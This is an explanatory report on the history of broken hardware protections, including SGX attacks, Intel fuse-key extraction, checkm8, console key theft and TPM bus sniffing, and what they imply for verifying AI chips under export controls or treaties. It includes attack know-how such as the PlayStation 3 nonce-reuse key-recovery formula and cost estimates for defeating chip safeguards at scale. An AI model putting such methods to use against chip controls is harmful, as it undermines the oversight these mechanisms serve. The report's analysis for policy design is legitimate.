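Ryan Hurst explains on the blog *Unmitigated Risk* that Intel designed SGX mainly to copy-protect media on desktop computers, such as Ultra HD Blu-ray films. An attacker who broke SGX would gain one film or one key. Cloud companies then adopted it for much more valuable secrets. The messaging service Signal uses it so that even its own servers cannot see who is contacting whom.

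Researchers began publishing attacks in 2017. The main ones differ greatly in how easily Intel could respond.

| Year | Attack | How it worked | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Tricked the processor into working briefly with protected data, which left traces in its cache | Yes |
| 2019 | Plundervolt | Lowered the processor's voltage until it made useful mistakes | Yes, by blocking software control of the voltage |
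| 2019 | ZombieLoad and RIDL | Recovered data left in the processor's internal buffers | Mostly |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Read old data through the part that handles interruptions | Yes |
| 2023 | Downfall | Recovered data left behind by an instruction that collects values from memory | Yes, but some programs ran slower |
| 2025 | TEE.fail | Watched encrypted data on the memory wires | No |
| 2026 | Gemini Lake key extraction | Read a root key out of the chip | No |

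Intel could stop many of the early attacks with updates because its processors run microcode, a layer of low-level instructions that Intel can change. After an update, a machine could obtain new attestation credentials, and verifiers could refuse any machine that still had the old ones.

Recovery was slow, however, because an update usually had to pass from Intel to the computer's manufacturer and then to its owner. If Intel had withdrawn trust immediately, services whose owners were still waiting for the update would have stopped. Hurst notes that researchers in 2022 found vulnerable machines that still had trusted status months after the flaws became public. During those months, customers could infer less from a valid report than they thought. Some updates also slowed computers down, and companies came under pressure to disable those updates.

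### The key that Intel cannot replace

The 2026 attack reached a part of the chip that no update can change. Intel stores secret keys in each processor by burning fuses. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* explains that burning destroys the conductors, so nobody can rewrite the fuses. Intel encrypts the keys before they reach the factory, which should protect them even if someone reads the fuses.

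In 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov read the fuse keys for SGX from a low-power Intel chip. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* pointed out that the keys were still encrypted and were useless without the Global Wrapping Key, a 128-bit key that Intel had built into the circuitry. Intel (2024) made the same point. On 31 March 2026 Ermolov announced that he had extracted the wrapping key as well.

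Intel (2026) replied that the problem affected only two related families of consumer chips, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, and did not affect TDX. Ermolov had physical access to the test machines, which lacked recent security updates and a recommended setting. Nobody has shown that the method works on a current server processor. These limits are important, but they would not reassure an inspector, because a chip's owner can also skip updates and choose unsafe settings.

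Hurst concludes that the attack compromises SGX's whole hierarchy of keys for that generation of chips. Intel had argued in 2024 that breaking the encryption would expose only the individual computer. Both could be right, because even if the wrapping key is the same throughout the generation, an attacker still has to read the encrypted fuse keys from each chip, which requires a new physical attack each time. That would protect the owners of other chips, but not a verifier that accepts reports from any genuine chip, because one stolen identity may be enough to deceive it.

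Intel made a modest change to its attestation service, which it described as informational. The change made the service refer to a security advisory for one of the affected chip models, which Intel had already stopped servicing regularly. Accelerators could face the same problem, since a country may keep using old chips after their maker stops servicing them.

SGX's record is a good guide to the CPU half of confidential AI, because Intel makes both SGX and TDX, and both share processor circuits with hostile software. It is a weaker guide to the GPU half. A lab can rent a whole GPU, which rules out many of the attacks that other software on the same processor made on SGX, and nobody has publicly extracted an identity key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The list of attacks on NVIDIA's design may also be shorter partly because researchers have had only about three years to study the H100, compared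 with ten for SGX.

### Phones, consoles and TPMs

CNAS cites everyday products as evidence that hardware can enforce rules. Apple's hardware stops an iPhone from running unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many video games use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs, to discourage cheating.

The iPhone is the best of these examples. Its Secure Enclave is a separate processor with its own encrypted memory, so someone who takes over the main processor cannot read the keys it holds. CNAS calls it highly reliable. But in 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the permanent boot code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold. The attack let someone with a cable connection to the phone bypass Apple's control over which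 software ran, but it did not by itself expose the Secure Enclave's secrets or all the owner's data.

Hiding weights on an AI chip from a thief resembles protecting the data on a stolen phone, while enforcing a training limit resembles stopping the phone's owner from installing an app. Phones have protected data from thieves better than they have restricted what their owners install.

Game consoles are a closer match for a training limit, because the owner is the attacker and has the machine at home. In 2002 Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, read a secret key from Microsoft's first Xbox by tapping the wires between two of its chips, much as TEE.fail later tapped memory wires. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent boot code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. NVIDIA corrected the code in later chips, but millions of consoles already sold stayed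 vulnerable. The H100's security processor also starts from permanent boot code, so a similar flaw there would remain for the life of the chip.

Sony made a different mistake with the PlayStation 3. Each signature on its software should have used a new random number k, as in the signatures that TEE.fail attacked, but Sony used the same k every time. Two signatures then satisfy

s₁ = k⁻¹(h₁ + rd) mod n and s₂ = k⁻¹(h₂ + rd) mod n

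Subtracting one from the other removes the private key d, which leaves

k = (h₁ − h₂)(s₁ − s₂)⁻¹ mod n

Every value on the right-hand side is known, so an attacker can calculate k and then d. In 2010 the group fail0verflow showed that it could calculate Sony's private keys this way and sign software that the console would accept as Sony's. If an authority that issued operating licences made the same mistake, anyone could license every chip that trusted that authority.

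NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards to keep them available for gamers. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* cites these limits as an example of a rule that hardware can enforce. In March 2021, weeks after the first restricted card went on sale, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed that card's limit. In May 2022, about 15 months after the card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that unlocked most of the restricted cards. The limits may have helped gamers in the meantime, but a treaty would need a limit that lasted longer.

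### What the record implies for expensive chips

These products protected a console or a phone worth a few hundred to perhaps a thousand dollars. A data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands, and CNAS describes one smuggling case that involved 2,400 AI chips. An attack that was too expensive for a hobbyist may therefore be worth paying for if you are a smuggler.

Heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reported in 2024 that Ermolov had been working on the protected areas of Intel's processors for about seven years. If an expert costs $500,000 a year, seven years of work cost $3.5 million. If that work produced a program that could unlock any chip of the same type, and the program were used on 10,000 GPUs, the research would cost $350 per GPU, about 1% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

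A physical attack is much less attractive if it has to be repeated on every chip. Suppose each chip needs $3,000 of laboratory work and one in five does not survive. The work on 10,000 chips would cost $30 million, and the 2,000 ruined chips, at $30,000 each, would cost another $60 million. That comes to more than $11,000 for each working chip. Designers should therefore worry most about weaknesses that an attacker can find once and use everywhere, such as a mistake in boot code or a signing key that all chips trust.

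One proposed design would put thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block would separately check for a valid licence before allowing essential operations, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by disabling one circuit. This would make physical attacks harder, but it would not help if an attacker stole a licensing key that all the blocks accepted.

TPMs teach a lesson about checking as well as breaking. Engineers designed them to show which software a computer had started. A TPM combines each new measurement with the previous result:

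new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Changing any step changes the final value, which makes tampering visible but also gives every permitted combination of software its own correct value. A computer with five acceptable firmware versions, four boot loaders, 20 kernels and ten configurations has 4,000 correct values (5 × 4 × 20 × 10). According to Hurst, nobody built the infrastructure to publish and maintain such values on a large scale, so a TPM could report what software had started, but a verifier often could not tell whether that software was acceptable.

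NVIDIA has avoided part of this problem by listing 64 measurements separately and publishing the expected values. The CPU's evidence is still harder to check. Hurst cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of respondents called validating attestation their biggest difficulty with confidential computing.

TPMs also have physical weaknesses. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing used a microcontroller costing less than $10 to read a disk-encryption key as it passed over exposed wires from a laptop's TPM to its CPU, even though the TPM had worked as designed.

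### Old protections and new threats

Hurst sees a pattern behind these failures. Engineers build a technology for one threat, and companies reuse it against another because it is already available. Companies began confirming logins by text message, although nobody had designed text messages for that, and criminals learned to intercept them. Companies likewise moved SGX from protecting films to protecting cloud servers. Customers then depend on the technology, which makes it hard to replace even when its weaknesses are well known.

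Hurst lists five assumptions that fail when a protection moves to the cloud. AI accelerators do better on some than on others.

| Assumption | Position for AI accelerators |
|---|---|
| The attacker does not share the victim's hardware | True of the GPU if the lab rents all of it, but often false of the CPU |
| The machine's owner is not the attacker | False in the cloud, and false for inspectors |
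| Nobody can break the root of trust | Unbroken in public on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, but broken on some Intel and AMD chips |
| Someone else will make attestation easy to check | Partly true, because NVIDIA publishes values for the GPU |
| Nobody will notice the cost in speed | False, since badly adapted software can lose a third of its throughput |

The argument is weak where Hurst writes that early SGX assumed an owner who was not an adversary, but also describes its original attacker as the computer's owner, who wanted to copy films. The second description fits copy protection better. The main changes in the cloud were that strangers shared the processor and the secrets became more valuable.

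Hurst also names Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as an exception. Amazon designed them for the cloud from the start and avoided many of the problems of shared hardware. NVIDIA's confidential mode is partly an exception too, because NVIDIA designed it for cloud customers who distrust the host. A lab that uses it to hide weights from a cloud company is using it roughly as intended.

NVIDIA built the GPU's attestation key to convince a customer that the chip is genuine, and excluded attackers who open the package from its threat model. If a government used the same GPU to verify a treaty, its inspectors would rely on the key against an owner who could open any number of packages. Hurst's warning applies most strongly to this use of the key.

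*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly predicts that, without a major effort, mechanisms on AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair, particularly if the mechanisms are complicated. That effort might include replacing millions of insecure chips. Chip makers also have commercial reasons not to delay a fast processor to improve its security block. The paper therefore suggests putting verification in separate hardware, which engineers could design for security alone and replace without replacing the accelerators.

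*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* is more hopeful about building checks into accelerators, but it still lists resistance to tampering, possibly by states, as an unsolved problem. CNAS agrees that existing mechanisms need significant hardening, because companies do not usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. CNAS's consumer examples therefore show that such mechanisms can be useful and popular, but not that they would withstand a hostile government. Lennart Heim, who researches AI hardware governance, has also urged people to temper their enthusiasm for these mechanisms.

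### When imperfect protection is worth having

A breakable protection can still be worth using if it makes attacks harder. Despite the long list of failures, Hurst calls confidential computing a significant improvement against curious administrators and ordinary software attacks. The early supercomputer safeguards also gained several years, although they depended on circumstances that did not last.

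This argument is strongest when an attacker has to repeat the attack on every chip and when a failure becomes visible. A smuggler who must open 10,000 GPUs needs a laboratory, trained staff and a lot of time, and each of those gives investigators something to find. The argument is weakest when one secret break works on every chip. The protection can then do harm, because inspectors who trust its reports may stop looking for other evidence.

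The speed of replacement matters too. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, a flawed generation of chips that provided all of it today would provide a third after one year and about 4% after three. A correction in the next generation would therefore soon cover most computing. This would help export controls that aim to keep a rival behind more than it would help a treaty with a fixed limit, because the old chips would still be as fast as before.

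| Lesson from earlier machines | Does it carry over to AI accelerators? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a machine does not reveal its use | Yes | A signed answer to a ping identifies the chip, not its work |
| Safeguards fail if nobody has the staff or the right to enforce them | Yes | Someone still has to investigate a chip that stops answering |
| Flaws in permanent boot code last as long as the chip | Yes | NVIDIA's GPUs also start from code that nobody can change |
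| Verifiers need published values for every approved version | Yes | A hash means nothing without one to compare it with |
| Technical limits go out of date | With changes | MTOPS limits had to rise, while limits on AI training may have to fall |
| Buyers can combine weaker machines | With changes | A frontier cluster needs far more chips, power and fast links than Avalon did |
| Updates can restore trust after an attack | With changes | They work for firmware, but not for stolen fuse keys or owners who refuse them |
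| Neighbours on the same processor can steal secrets | With changes | A lab can rent whole GPUs, but its CPU may still leak |
| Large machines that need the maker's support are easy to control | With changes | Data centres are conspicuous, but a smuggler can hide single GPUs and run them without NVIDIA's help |
| Phones show that hardware can enforce rules on its owner | No, for a treaty | A state has more money, more time and a larger prize than a phone's owner |
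| A long record without a public break proves that a design is safe | No | Researchers have studied these GPUs for only a few years, and states may keep their attacks secret |
| Controls on computing always fail | No | The safeguards of the 1980s worked while supercomputers were few and hard to run |
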